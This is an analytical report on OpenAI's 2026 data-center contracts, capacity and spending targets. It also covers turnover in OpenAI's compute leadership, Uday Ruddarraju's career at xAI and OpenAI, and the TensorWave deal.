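Most of the other companies Katti thanked had large agreements with OpenAI before he arrived. The investment firm Bernstein values the contracts with Oracle at about $300 billion and with Microsoft at about $250 billion, according to *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026). CoreWeave's is worth up to $22.4 billion, but OpenAI hasn't promised to spend that much. All three date from 2025, before Katti joined in November, as do agreements with the chip companies Broadcom (10 gigawatts of custom chips) and AMD (6 gigawatts).

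Cerebras, which makes unusually large chips for running models quickly, agreed in January 2026 to supply OpenAI with 750 megawatts of computing capacity through 2028. Google also rents servers to OpenAI, but the two companies don't seem to have published the size of their agreement.

Adding the chip agreements to the sites would count the same capacity twice, because every gigawatt of chips needs a gigawatt of data center. Nvidia puts OpenAI's existing and planned commitments to Nvidia equipment at about 12 gigawatts, rising to about 16 if Nvidia extends its support in Ohio to the whole campus. The first 4.25 gigawatts of the Ohio campus must therefore be part of the 12. Chip agreements are also weaker evidence of future capacity than leases or power contracts, because they can be announced long before anyone has found a building for the chips.

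### How much is already running

OpenAI's operating capacity is far smaller. The company used 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to company figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, believes these figures refer to the power for computing equipment. The figures cover all the data centers OpenAI used, most of which belonged to other companies.

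OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a newer total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that the company committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, so the total must have grown. But capacity in gigawatts may not have tripled, since newer chips cost more and part of the money may go toward capacity that opens later.

Epoch AI's estimates for individual sites depend less on OpenAI's own claims. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a data center needs cooling equipment in proportion to its computing power. Epoch's researchers look for this equipment in satellite and drone images, estimate how much power it could support, and combine the result with company statements and regulatory filings. The method works well for checking whether a building exists and is nearly ready, but it can't measure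 how heavily the chips inside are used.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, updated on November 1, 2026, puts the computing power of the campus in Abilene, Texas, at 824 megawatts. Oracle owns the chips there, which are equivalent to about a million of Nvidia's older H100s. Epoch estimates the capital cost at $31.2 billion, or nearly $38 billion per gigawatt. Its April estimate of the campus's computing power was 0.6 gigawatts, so Abilene apparently grew by about a third in half a year.

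Abilene was the only large Stargate site in operation that spring. The other six US sites were under construction, and the seven together should exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026).

Most of the computing capacity that opened for OpenAI in 2026 came from contracts that others had signed in 2024 and 2025. Katti could help finish those sites on time, but construction takes so long that the capacity from the agreements he worked on will open mainly from 2028 onward.

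### What was new under Katti

OpenAI already had enormous goals for computing capacity when Katti joined in November 2025. That month, HSBC calculated that the company was aiming for 36 gigawatts by the end of the decade, Fortune (2025) reported. The following April, the target was 30 gigawatts by 2030, according to Carroll, the editor of the trade site Converge Digest. The target therefore did not grow in Katti's first months and may have shrunk slightly. But during the year, more of the planned capacity gained a site, a power supply and a company responsible for building it.

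In spring 2026 OpenAI announced that it had already reached its 2029 goal of 10 gigawatts in the United States. It had contracted 3 of the 10 in the previous 90 days, including Amazon's 2, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. The other 7 date from before about the start of 2026, and much of that capacity probably predates Katti. Georgia and Ohio later added another 11 gigawatts, so Katti can reach his "double-digit" figure without counting capacity his predecessors secured.

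It is a gross figure, however. Over the same period OpenAI turned down an expansion in Abilene, paused a project in Britain and dropped one in Norway. The published passages of Katti's post mention none of these, and a net total can't be calculated without their sizes.

Katti's personal share of the credit is harder to judge, but it probably differs between the projects. The case for crediting him is strongest in Georgia, where OpenAI led the work itself. Constantin reported that Katti oversaw that project, and Katti presented its cost estimate to the press. Constantin reported that he also oversaw the Ohio project, but SB Energy and its partners had found the land and begun work on the power supply before OpenAI signed, and Nvidia's guarantee surely needed Huang's approval. The joint announcement quotes Huang, Altman, SoftBank's chief executive and a co-head of SB Energy, but not Katti.

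The Amazon agreement came three months after Katti arrived and before he took over Stargate in March. It was tied to a $50 billion investment in OpenAI. Only the company's top leaders could have negotiated that investment, although Katti may have worked out the technical terms. Leasing and renting in general fit the strategy TechRadar described in August, when OpenAI was reportedly returning to leasing entire facilities.

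### The spending targets

At least four figures for OpenAI's planned spending were in circulation during Katti's year, and they don't all measure the same thing.

| Figure | Date and origin | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | 2025, Altman | Developing 30 GW, over about eight years |
| About $600 billion | February 2026, an unnamed source | Total compute spending through 2030 |
| About $750 billion | July 2026, an unnamed source | Compute spending through 2030, with new cloud contracts |
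| $856 billion | July 2026, investor presentation | Compute spending; the exact scope is unclear |

The $1.4 trillion figure works out to about $47 billion per gigawatt. Since that is close to Huang's price for a complete data center, it must include chips as well as buildings. CGTN (2026), which carried a Reuters report, cites the figure alongside the newer target of roughly $600 billion. The newer target is less than half as large, but much of the difference could come from its shorter period rather than from a cut. In Ohio, for example, OpenAI pays only for finished buildings, so by the end of 2030 it will have paid for at most about three years of a 20-year lease, and nothing for the buildings that open in 2031 and 2032.

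The $750 billion figure, still circulating when Katti announced his departure in October, comes from a July 22 report in The Wall Street Journal, according to Quartz (2026). The newspaper relied on one person with knowledge of OpenAI's projections. The report's opening paragraph, reproduced in OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up* (2026), attributes the increase to new agreements with cloud companies and describes the spending as a source of tension between Altman and Friar. The report appeared on the day OpenAI announced the Georgia project and almost four weeks before it announced the Ohio one, so it is unclear how much of either project the $750 billion includes.

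In September, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reported a still higher figure, $856 billion, from an investor presentation. The presentation also dates from July, so the two figures may include different costs or cover different years. It projected that OpenAI would burn $278 billion in cash, less than the company had forecast earlier. OpenAI was evidently telling investors that its revenue would grow faster than its computing costs.

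Bernstein's November estimate is based on OpenAI's contracts, not the company's projections. OpenAI's disclosed agreements would cost $614 billion through 2030 if every project went ahead on schedule, 杨 reported, and delays or cancellations would lower that amount. The remainder of the $750 billion could be contracts OpenAI hasn't disclosed or purchases it hasn't yet made. Bernstein expects annual spending to peak at $184 billion in 2031, just after the period the targets cover.

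Even the lowest of these totals requires very rapid growth. If the $600 billion covers 2026 to 2030, OpenAI's $50 billion for 2026 leaves $550 billion for the next four years, or nearly $140 billion a year. OpenAI's revenue was $13 billion in 2025, and CGTN reported that the company had told investors to expect more than $280 billion by 2030, over 20 times as much. In November 2025, HSBC projected a funding gap of $207 billion by 2030, which OpenAI would have to close with loans, new shares or higher revenue.

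## Reorganizations and departures in the compute team during 2026

At least five senior members of the compute organization, which was responsible for turning these contracts into working data centers, left in 2026 before Katti did: Keith Heyde early in the year; Peter Hoeschele, Shamez Hemani and Anuj Saharan around April; and Chris Malone in August. OpenAI also reorganized the group in March and again in the summer.

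OpenAI seems to have confirmed only four of those five exits, and it explained none of them. Much of the other information comes from unnamed people who spoke to one journalist, Anissa Gardizy. She reported the March and April changes for The Information and the August one for The Wall Street Journal, and many other outlets repeated her reporting.

### The exits of Hoeschele, Hemani and Saharan

On April 9, Gardizy reported in *OpenAI Stargate Leaders Depart in Latest Shakeup to Data Center Strategy* that three executives who had helped launch Stargate had left OpenAI or were about to. One person with direct knowledge said Hoeschele, who had played a key role in the launch, had already left. Two others said Hemani and Saharan had told colleagues they were leaving. Hemani worked on compute strategy and business development, and Saharan was another leader in the compute organization.

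OpenAI then confirmed the departures. "We're grateful for the contributions Peter, Shamez, and Anuj have made," a spokesperson said, as quoted by Analytics Insight.

Later accounts differ on who left with Hoeschele, and that statement is the best evidence. In October, Constantin wrote that Hoeschele had left for Meta with two colleagues, whom the trade publication Data Center Dynamics had named as Heyde and Hemani. But OpenAI named Saharan, not Heyde. The Deep Dive reported that Heyde, the director of physical infrastructure, had left before the March reorganization, at least three weeks before Gardizy's April article.

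Heyde is easy to confuse with the people who left OpenAI for Meta, since he also worked on Stargate and left at about the same time. He had come to OpenAI from Meta, where he coordinated the supply chain for its first cluster of 100,000 GPUs, according to Data Center Dynamics. None of these accounts mentions his next employer.

The sources also disagree about where the three went. Analytics Insight cited reports that all of them would join the same unnamed startup. Bloomberg's *Former OpenAI Stargate Leaders Plan to Join Meta Platforms* (2026), published a day or so after the first news, reported that they were going to Meta, citing people who asked for anonymity because the move wasn't public yet. Hoodline's *Bay Area AI Arms Race Heats Up* (2026), from a local news site that uses AI assistance, reported that the three would help build a new compute organization at Meta and that Meta declined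 to comment.

The evidence for Meta is stronger than the evidence for a startup. Bloomberg named Meta and relied on its own sources, while the startup account neither named the company nor described its business. Constantin still named Meta as the destination six months later. Outlook Business' *The Stargate Shift* also names Meta, but it adds little evidence because it took the news from another outlet.

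None of the three seems to have given a public reason for leaving, but their original task had shrunk. GMT8 Press' *OpenAI executive Peter Hoeschele leaves the company* (2026) describes Hoeschele as a member of the first Stargate team, which was meant to help OpenAI build and operate its own data centers. It reports that OpenAI gave up this approach in 2025 because it had trouble raising money and found the joint venture with SoftBank and Oracle difficult to work with. Analytics Insight reported that OpenAI didn't plan to replace Hoeschele directly, which fits this account, since a company that still wanted to build most of its own sites would probably have looked for a successor.

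### The summer reorganization

When Katti arrived in November 2025, OpenAI already had a head of compute and infrastructure, Ruddarraju. Morris's *OpenAI Promotes Compute Infrastructure Leader to CTO Role* gives him that title for his first year at the company, which began in July 2025. GMT8 Press describes Katti's job in almost the same words. The two executives therefore had overlapping titles for about eight months, and the published accounts don't make clear who had the final say on what.

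OpenAI created the role of compute CTO (chief technology officer for compute) in July 2026 and promoted Ruddarraju to it. In his LinkedIn announcement, quoted in Outlook Business' *Who Is Uday Ruddaraju?*, he credited the compute team with bringing capacity online quickly and with the systems work behind models such as GPT-5.6. His responsibilities evidently included the software that training runs depend on, as well as buildings and power.

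In the other change, Malone, who led the data center group, began reporting to Katti instead of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. TechRadar, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that this happened some weeks before Malone left in August.

That date is hard to reconcile with the accounts from March. The Deep Dive wrote then that the leaders of three infrastructure groups, including one responsible for data center design, had previously reported to Brockman and now reported to Katti. Malone's group may have stayed under Brockman until the summer, or he may have moved to Katti with the others in March and TechRadar's article makes the change look more recent than it was.

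### Malone's exit and the division of his work

Malone joined OpenAI in March 2025, two months after the launch of Stargate. According to Baxtel, he had spent nearly five years at Meta as a distinguished engineer, a senior technical rank, and almost 12 years at Google working on data centers and hardware. He left OpenAI after 17 months. *Data center leader leaves OpenAI, latest in wave of high-level departures* (Hess, 2026) dates his exit to the week of August 17, the same week OpenAI announced the Ohio campus.

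Gardizy broke the news of Malone's departure on August 24, and an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed it to Bloomberg that day, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms its data centre chief left as it pivots to leasing*. OpenAI gave no reason, and Malone did not immediately answer a message from Bloomberg.

OpenAI said that it had reorganized its infrastructure staff "to support the scale and pace of our work" and that it had a strong and experienced data center team. The outlets differ on when this happened. Outlook Business quotes the spokesperson as saying "earlier this year", while Fortune (2026) has "recently reorganized", although both attribute the statement to CNBC. The first wording would fit March or July, and the second fits July better. OpenAI confirmed the reorganization but did not confirm that it was the reason Malone left.

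The rest of the August news came from unnamed sources, who said OpenAI had appointed a chief technology officer for computing capacity and was reviving some data center projects, especially those where it would lease the entire facility. A short Jiemian News notice, carried on the Chinese portal Sina, separates these claims from what the spokesperson confirmed, which many longer articles do not.

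Ruddarraju was the new technology chief, but several reports did not identify him as such. TechRadar wrote that Malone's work had gone to three executives and an unnamed CTO, which counted Ruddarraju twice because he was one of the three. Constantin wrote in October that OpenAI had refused to name the CTO in August. If it did, the refusal was odd, because Ruddarraju had announced the job himself a month earlier and Baxtel named him within two days of the first report on Malone's exit.

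OpenAI divided Malone's work among three people. Ruddarraju took over the data center team as a whole. Spas Lazarov, a former Apple director with experience in the data center and energy industries, leads data center engineering. Brent Mayo, who, like Ruddarraju, came from xAI, leads the program for building and delivering sites.

OpenAI hasn't published job descriptions, but the titles suggest how the work is divided. Engineering normally covers the building's design, including how power enters, how the cooling works and how much equipment each room can hold. Build and delivery would cover contractors, equipment orders, schedules and the tests a building must pass before anyone installs chips.

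The two jobs depend on each other. If a new generation of chips needed twice as much power per rack, Lazarov's engineers would have to redesign the cooling, and Mayo's contractors might have to tear out pipes they had just installed. Malone could have settled this conflict within his own group. Now the decision presumably goes to Ruddarraju, who can also ask whether the company should use those chips at that site.

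TechRadar took the division of Malone's job among three people as a sign that his exit had been coming for some time. This is plausible, since OpenAI is unlikely to have found and briefed all three within a few days. However, the division doesn't show whether the plan to split the job or Malone's decision to leave came first. OpenAI may have split the job and left him with too little to do, or he may have told his managers early that he wanted to leave, giving them time to spread the work.

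### Building a site or leasing one

The Next Web described the August changes as a pivot to leasing, arguing that Stargate was a construction program and that leasing is a form of procurement. That description is accurate if the changes are compared with the original January 2025 plan, in which OpenAI would own data centers and depend less on cloud companies.

The change went against the preference for renting servers that Gardizy reported in March 2026. A company that leases a whole data center has to arrange for the chips, the network and usually the staff to run them. By reviving such projects, OpenAI was taking back some of the work it had recently given up.

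Money was the main reason it had given up that work. The Deep Dive wrote that lenders refused to finance huge construction costs for a company that had yet to make a profit. Katti called lenders "very conservative" and said their fear of a boom-and-bust cycle was understandable. He was also concerned that construction ran on a three-year cycle while the company's needs were changing every three months.

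If OpenAI built a $30 billion site itself, a 10% overrun from more expensive labor or transformers would cost the company and its lenders $3 billion. If it leased the site at a fixed rent, the developer would bear that cost but would charge a higher rent for taking the risk.

However, a lease doesn't protect the tenant from every cost of a delay. AI companies often have to order chips long before a building is ready. If $40 billion of chips for a one-gigawatt site are useful for five years, they lose about $8 billion of their value per year, or nearly $700 million for every month they sit in a warehouse. Whoever owns the chips takes this loss, and a developer is unlikely to agree to penalties large enough to cover it. So even a tenant has to watch the construction closely.

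A company that builds its own data centers can design the power, cooling and network for its own workloads and any chips of its own. A tenant can negotiate many of the same features before construction starts, but the developer will resist anything too unusual because it also has to think about the next tenant. Changes after signing are expensive, which matters if needs really change every three months. A customer that rents servers has the least control and mostly takes what the cloud company offers.

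The Next Web wrote that a tenant takes capacity somebody else has already financed, while a builder has to start with land, permits and a grid connection. This makes leasing faster when a building is finished or half-finished, but not for OpenAI's two largest new projects. The first part of the leased campus in Ohio should open in 2028, the same year power reaches the site OpenAI is developing itself in Georgia. At sites this large, the time needed for power plants and transmission lines seems to matter more than who owns the buildings. The projects OpenAI was reviving in August may include smaller ones that could open sooner, but the reports don't identify them.

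Building and leasing data centers also require different staff. To build, a company needs people who can buy land, obtain permits, negotiate with a utility and supervise contractors. To lease, it mostly needs lawyers and finance specialists, along with engineers who can check the developer's plans and notice early when a project is falling behind. A company that builds also needs electricity specialists, as does a tenant that pays for its own power. In August, OpenAI advertised for someone to lead power trading, The Next Web reported.

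The Next Web argues that a data center program depends on relationships with utilities, planning authorities and builders, and that these belong to individuals. This is slightly overstated, because a utility's contract is with the company and stays in force when an executive leaves. But a successor may not know which deadlines are flexible or what a local official promised in a meeting. In a lease, the developer holds most of these relationships, so OpenAI is more exposed to turnover in its own team in Georgia than in Ohio.

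### How the Georgia site fits

The Georgia site complicates the account that OpenAI switched from building data centers to leasing them. In March, The Deep Dive reported that OpenAI had scrapped its plans to build and own data centers. That month OpenAI also limited its use of the Abilene campus to 1.2 gigawatts instead of the planned 2, according to Oladimeji. In July, however, it announced the Georgia site, which Constantin calls the first that OpenAI designed and led itself. The reports about leasing came in August.

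Part of the contradiction disappears if "designed and led" doesn't mean "owned". When OpenAI announced the project, it had not settled the financing or the operating model. It could design the site, manage the construction, then sell the buildings to an investor and lease them back. This would let OpenAI control the design without borrowing the full cost. OpenAI would bear nearly all of the construction risk if the investor bought the finished buildings, but would probably share it if the investor paid for construction from the start.

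It is also possible that OpenAI wants several kinds of capacity at once. Compute Forecast's *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts* describes a mix of leased sites, sites developed by partners and OpenAI's own large projects. The new division of duties offers limited support for this reading. OpenAI would probably not need a whole program for building and delivery if it planned only to rent, but a tenant also has to fit out a leased data center and install its equipment.

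Heyde, who The Deep Dive says vocally supported OpenAI building its own data centers, left months before the company announced one, as did Hoeschele. Malone left about a month after the announcement, and Katti, who oversaw the project, gave notice less than two months after that. Ruddarraju, Lazarov and Mayo will have to carry out a plan that others began.

### The structure before and after October 14

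By early October, Katti and Ruddarraju shared leadership of the compute organization. The table combines the reports from August and October. OpenAI has not published its own chart.

| Area | Just before October 14 | Just after |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate and commercial partnerships | Katti | Ruddarraju |
| Data center team | Ruddarraju | Ruddarraju |
| Data center engineering | Lazarov | Lazarov (no reported change) |
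| Building and delivery | Mayo | Mayo (no reported change) |
| GPT-Infra | Katti | Richard Ho |

It is unclear whether Ruddarraju reported to Katti before the October change. Malone had reported to Katti, and Ruddarraju took over Malone's team, so he may have reported to Katti for at least that part of his work and then moved up into his manager's job. But Constantin describes the change as bringing compute and infrastructure together under one executive, which suggests that the two men had run separate areas as colleagues and that Ruddarraju added Katti's to his own.

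The commercial staff changed least. Constantin, summarizing a Bloomberg report from the day of the announcement, wrote that the business leaders under Katti are keeping their jobs. She didn't name them, but they probably include the people who deal with cloud companies and chipmakers, and perhaps those who took charge of the revived leasing projects in August. Anyone who led the partnerships group throughout the year, however, has reported to three people: Brockman until March, then Katti, and now Ruddarraju.

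## Uday Ruddarraju's career and the job he took over

Ruddarraju is a software engineer who spent about 11 years at eBay and the trading app Robinhood before he moved into AI. At xAI he ran infrastructure engineering while the company built Colossus, a supercomputer in Memphis, Tennessee, and trained Grok 3 on it. This gave him direct experience of the technical side of his new job. Published accounts of his career contain much less about contracts, financing and power supply, which became a larger part of his work in October 2026.

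### From Hyderabad to Robinhood

Ruddarraju was born in Hyderabad, India, and studied computer science there at the Chaitanya Bharathi Institute of Technology. He interned at Amazon Web Services while in college, according to Outlook Business. He moved to the United States in 2011 for a master's degree at the University of Minnesota, as Deccan Chronicle's *Hyderabad’s Ruddarraju from CBIT is OpenAI Compute CTO* (2026) reports.

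Ruddarraju worked at eBay from 2013 to 2018 as a software engineer on cloud systems and platforms. He spent nearly six years at Robinhood, according to *OpenAI elevates Uday Ruddaraju to CTO* (Kumar, 2026). He joined as a staff software engineer, became a principal engineer, and ended as senior director of engineering and head of infrastructure. These dates are consistent, but several articles rely on his LinkedIn profile, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

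The work at both companies differed from AI training, where one failure can stop every machine in a large run. A shopping site or trading app handles millions of small, separate requests. If one server fails, the software sends its requests to another, and most customers notice nothing.

### Colossus and Grok 3

Ruddarraju became head of infrastructure engineering at xAI and the social network X in June 2024. xAI was then trying to build a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in a few months. Elon Musk had received quotes of 18 to 24 months for a new data center, according to *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, a blog post by the infrastructure company Introl. xAI instead took over a former Electrolux appliance factory, which had plenty of floor space but only 15 megawatts of power at first.

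Tom's Hardware's *First in-depth look at Elon Musk's 100,000 GPU AI cluster* reported that the assembly took 122 days. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said it took 19 days, a figure that Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer* repeats. Huang was probably counting only the final installation, after the building, power and cooling were ready.

When Ruddarraju left xAI in July 2025, he wrote that he had at first thought his colleagues were "absolutely nuts for thinking we could deploy 100K GPUs in 4 months". News India Times' *xAI’s head of Infrastructure Engineering resigns; joins OpenAI* quotes the post, in which he also recalled that the site wasn't fully functional when he arrived. xAI later doubled the cluster to more than 200,000 GPUs. Brockman publicly welcomed Ruddarraju and three other new hires to OpenAI.

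### Why a cluster of 100,000 GPUs is hard to run

Electricity is the first difficulty. If each GPU needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, 100,000 of them need 150 megawatts, ten times what the Memphis factory had at first. Demand also changes abruptly, because during training the chips calculate at the same time and then pause together to exchange results. If each pause cut consumption by a third, demand would drop by 50 megawatts and rise again every few seconds. Power plants can't adjust that fast, so operators use batteries to smooth the changes or keep the chips busy with useless calculations during the pauses.

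Cooling is also difficult. Each of xAI's racks holds 64 GPUs and, at the same assumed rate, gives off almost 100 kilowatts of heat, about as much as 60 household space heaters. Fans can't easily remove that much heat from such a small space, so Colossus uses direct liquid cooling, according to *xAI Colossus*, a page by Supermicro, which supplied some of the servers. Coolant flows through metal plates attached to the chips and carries the heat away. This works well, but it adds pumps, valves and thousands of hoses that can leak or clog, and a chip that gets too hot slows itself down to avoid damage.

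One slow chip can slow an entire training run. In the simplest arrangement, each group of GPUs holds a copy of the model and processes different data. After each step, the groups combine the corrections they calculated to keep the copies identical, and no group can start the next step until the slowest has finished. If a step normally takes five seconds and a bad cable adds half a second, the whole run slows by about 9%, as if xAI had switched off 9,000 GPUs.

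The network that carries these corrections is therefore nearly as important as the chips. Colossus had almost 200 groups of 512 GPUs each, connected by Nvidia's version of Ethernet, the standard technology for computer networks. When thousands of machines send data at once, some links can become congested while others sit unused. Engineers have to spread the traffic evenly and be able to find a single faulty connection among tens of thousands.

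### How small fault rates add up

xAI doesn't seem to have published a fault rate for Colossus, but a hypothetical example shows the scale of the problem. Suppose that each GPU, together with its memory, cables and share of the server, has a serious fault once every five years on average. That is very reliable, and the owner of a single GPU could expect to run it for a month with a 98% chance of no trouble.

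If each GPU had a fault once every five years on average, or about every 43,800 hours, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every 26 minutes, or about 55 a day. The chance of an hour without a fault would be about one in ten. If every fault stopped the run and engineers had to restart from the beginning, they could never finish training a model.

They avoid this by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters and the other data needed to continue. After a fault, software replaces the broken server with a spare, loads the latest checkpoint on all the machines and resumes the run, so only the work since that checkpoint is lost.

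Suppose the cluster in the example saves a checkpoint every ten minutes and takes five minutes to restart. Each fault then wastes ten minutes on average, half in lost work and half in restarting. With 55 faults a day, the 100,000 chips do no useful work for about nine hours. Saving every three minutes would reduce the lost work from 4.6 hours a day to 1.4, but if training paused for ten seconds at each save, the pauses would take up 1.3 hours a day instead of 0.4. Cutting the restart from five minutes to one would recover a further 3.7 hours a day, so a good infrastructure team puts much of its effort into fast restarts.

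Not every fault stops a run, and engineers can design the software to continue without a few machines. But a damaged chip can be worse than a crash if it keeps running and produces wrong numbers, which then spread to the rest of the cluster through the shared corrections. The team may notice only when the model stops improving, and then has to find a checkpoint from before the damage.

### How much of this was Ruddarraju's work

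Press accounts of Ruddarraju's role in Colossus differ widely. Entrepreneur India wrote that he led its development, and NDTV called him "instrumental" in it. South First's *Hyderabad-born techie Uday Ruddarraju named new CTO of OpenAI Compute* (2026) says only that he contributed to Colossus and Grok 3. He wrote that he had "played a small part in shaping the future of AI Compute", which may be modesty, and he was referring to the whole field, not only Colossus.

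The dates suggest that Ruddarraju didn't start the project. The cluster had been online for almost two months when Tom's Hardware described a video tour of the site that Supermicro promoted in late October 2024. Counting back 122 days from the start of September gives early May, about a month before Ruddarraju joined. Musk and others had presumably chosen the site and set the schedule by then, which fits Ruddarraju's memory that his new colleagues already believed in the four-month plan.

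Other companies also did much of the work. Supermicro and Dell worked with xAI on the construction, and Nvidia supplied the chips and the network. xAI's researchers designed and trained the model. In his farewell post, Ruddarraju thanked the research team and an infrastructure team that "met impossible expectations".

It is reasonable to credit Ruddarraju with leading the team that kept Colossus running after its first assembly, but not with creating it. He was head of infrastructure engineering when the cluster came online, when xAI doubled it and when the company trained Grok 3. Someone in that position normally decides how to organize repairs, which problems to fix first and whom to hire.

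Ruddarraju became OpenAI's head of compute and infrastructure in July 2025 and its compute CTO in July 2026. His contribution in both roles is also hard to isolate because Brockman and Katti oversaw other parts of the same work.

### What the larger job adds

Constantin reported that Ruddarraju said he must spend more time on the commercial side, which fits his mostly technical record. When Katti arrived from Intel, his gap was on the technical side.

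Engineering experience helps in negotiating contracts because a supplier's promises can sound better than they are. If each repair took one day in the hypothetical cluster with 55 faults a day, only about 55 of the 100,000 GPUs would be out of service at a time, and the supplier could truthfully advertise that 99.9% of them were working. But the customer's training run might stop every 26 minutes. A buyer who has run such a cluster would ask for limits on interruptions and spare servers nearby, not just a high percentage of working chips.

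Ruddarraju's preparation for arranging financing is less obvious. The Georgia site still needed financing in July. On a $30 billion loan, half a percentage point of interest comes to $150 million a year. Friar and OpenAI's finance department can help arrange such loans, but he has to tell them how much capacity the company needs and when, and whether a cheaper building would cause technical problems later.

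Power supply involves both kinds of work. At xAI the urgent task was to get about 150 megawatts to an existing building. OpenAI is to receive more than 20 times as much in Georgia by 2032, under an arrangement with a utility. Ruddarraju's technical background should help OpenAI keep its promise to cut consumption there when demand is high, because engineers can save a checkpoint, pause a training run and resume it hours later.

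Ruddarraju's experience with fast construction will be most useful near the end of each project. Nobody can build the power plants for the Ohio campus in 122 days, but once a building has power, installing and testing the chips a month sooner adds a month of use from equipment worth tens of billions of dollars.

Dealing with partners may be the largest change for Ruddarraju, but other OpenAI executives share this work. AMD's Lisa Su told Fortune (2025) that Brockman's insistence on thinking big was essential to AMD's 2025 agreement with OpenAI. Ruddarraju still needs to become a competent negotiator, but OpenAI's largest deals probably won't depend on him alone. The projects he inherited are mostly American, and Constantin noted that Europe barely figures in them.

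### The first weeks after the handover

OpenAI's compute plans continued without obviously changing direction in the weeks after October 14. Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'* that the company was trying to make its data centers more popular by renaming them, but the idea more likely came from the communications staff than from Ruddarraju.

The compute organization's clearest action is an agreement with TensorWave, a Las Vegas cloud company that uses only AMD hardware. TensorWave announced on November 16 that it would supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of computing capacity for six years. Dina (2026) reports in *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity* that the capacity will come from AMD's MI455X chips at several US sites and that OpenAI will be the only tenant. The first part should open in the first half of 2027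 and the rest by early 2028. The companies did not disclose the price or the locations.

The figure covers only the computing equipment, not the cooling. If each chip needed three kilowatts, including its share of the server, 457 megawatts would power about 150,000 chips. That is 50% more than the first version of Colossus had, though TensorWave will spread its chips across several sites.

For OpenAI, this is a form of renting and part of its 6-gigawatt partnership with AMD. TensorWave's president puts the company's share of the partnership at about 8%, according to Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026), an investor-style blog post. According to the post, the companies haven't made fully clear whether the 457 megawatts count toward the 6 gigawatts or are additional.

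The answer could affect OpenAI's finances. Under the 2025 agreement, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million of its shares for one cent each. OpenAI earns this right in stages as it receives AMD's chips, and the last stage also requires AMD's share price to reach $600. At that price, all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion. OpenAI therefore has a reason to use AMD's chips even where another supplier's might suit it slightly better.

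TensorWave may have trouble delivering on time. It operates 35 megawatts today, so it has to grow about thirteenfold in little more than a year. It plans to increase its staff from 225 to more than 1,000 by the end of 2027. Earlier in November, it stopped working with the developer of the Matador project in Texas, where it had expected to lease 222 megawatts, almost half of what OpenAI needs. TensorWave says it has more than 2 gigawatts of long-term data center capacity under contract, but Nexithon Technologies doubts that all of it has power and permits.

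Financing is another risk. At the prices Nvidia expects for its own systems, chips for 457 megawatts would cost $16 billion to $21 billion. AMD's may be cheaper, but the $350 million that TensorWave raised in June would still cover only a few percent of the bill. TensorWave will probably have to borrow most of the rest, using OpenAI's six-year commitment as its main argument to lenders. AMD's venture arm has invested in TensorWave, so AMD is helping to finance a buyer of its own chips, as Nvidia is in Ohio.

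### Why the date of the deal means little

TensorWave announced the agreement on a Monday, the day after Katti's planned last day at OpenAI. There is little evidence that it was Ruddarraju's first deal or that it had to wait until Katti was gone.

The partnership with AMD is older than Katti's time at OpenAI. In July 2026, TensorWave was already planning to install the same AMD systems, according to Converge Digest's *TensorWave Expands AI Cloud with AMD Helios Rackscale*, and Katti appeared with Su to discuss them. The TensorWave announcement came 33 days after the news of the handover. Companies rarely negotiate a six-year contract for several custom-designed sites that quickly, so most of the talks probably happened while Katti ran commercial partnerships. Ruddarraju, as compute CTO, may well have judged the technical plans during the same months.

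The companies also had other reasons to choose that date. Nexithon Technologies noted that the announcement came a day before Nvidia's quarterly results, when investors were paying close attention to AI chips.

Ruddarraju was the OpenAI executive Dina quoted, but he would have been quoted no matter who had negotiated the contract. He said only that OpenAI was excited to advance its "previously announced partnership with AMD". The article still called him chief technology officer for compute, so he seems to have kept that title when he took over the rest of the organization.

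## Competing explanations for the departure

Katti's only stated reason for leaving OpenAI was that he wanted "to build something new". Three explanations fit at least some of the evidence. He may want to start another company, as he has done before. OpenAI may be struggling to keep senior people before its planned stock market listing. Or OpenAI, which has secured so much capacity, may now need a leader who can get it built and running.

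Most of the public argument about OpenAI's departures dates from August 2026, two months before Katti's announcement. Journalists, investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were discussing other people's departures, so their remarks apply to Katti only as far as his case is similar. More than one of the explanations can be true.

### Starting another company

Katti is the main source for this explanation. Kumar and other journalists repeated it, but none seems to have confirmed it independently.

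There is still a good case that Katti left to start a company. He has co-founded two, and he spent a year negotiating with many of the largest suppliers of chips, servers and data centers. Few people know what all of them charge and where they are short of capacity. Prices and chips change every year, so a founder who wants to use this knowledge has reason to start soon.

The timing also makes sense because Katti left after OpenAI announced the Ohio deal, the largest of his year, in August. Leaving in July would have taken him out of the final negotiations, and the campus is not due to be finished until 2032. He gave a month's notice, and his successor had been at OpenAI for 15 months. He had also left his top post at Intel after less than a year, as Bloomberg Law noted at the time, so a short stay is not unusual for him.

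However, a new venture is also a convenient explanation when the real reason is awkward. Two months earlier, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's former chief operating officer, used almost the same words, saying he was leaving to "start something new" without naming the venture (Forlini, 2026, *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*). Both men may have meant what they wrote, but the phrase alone is weak evidence of why either left.

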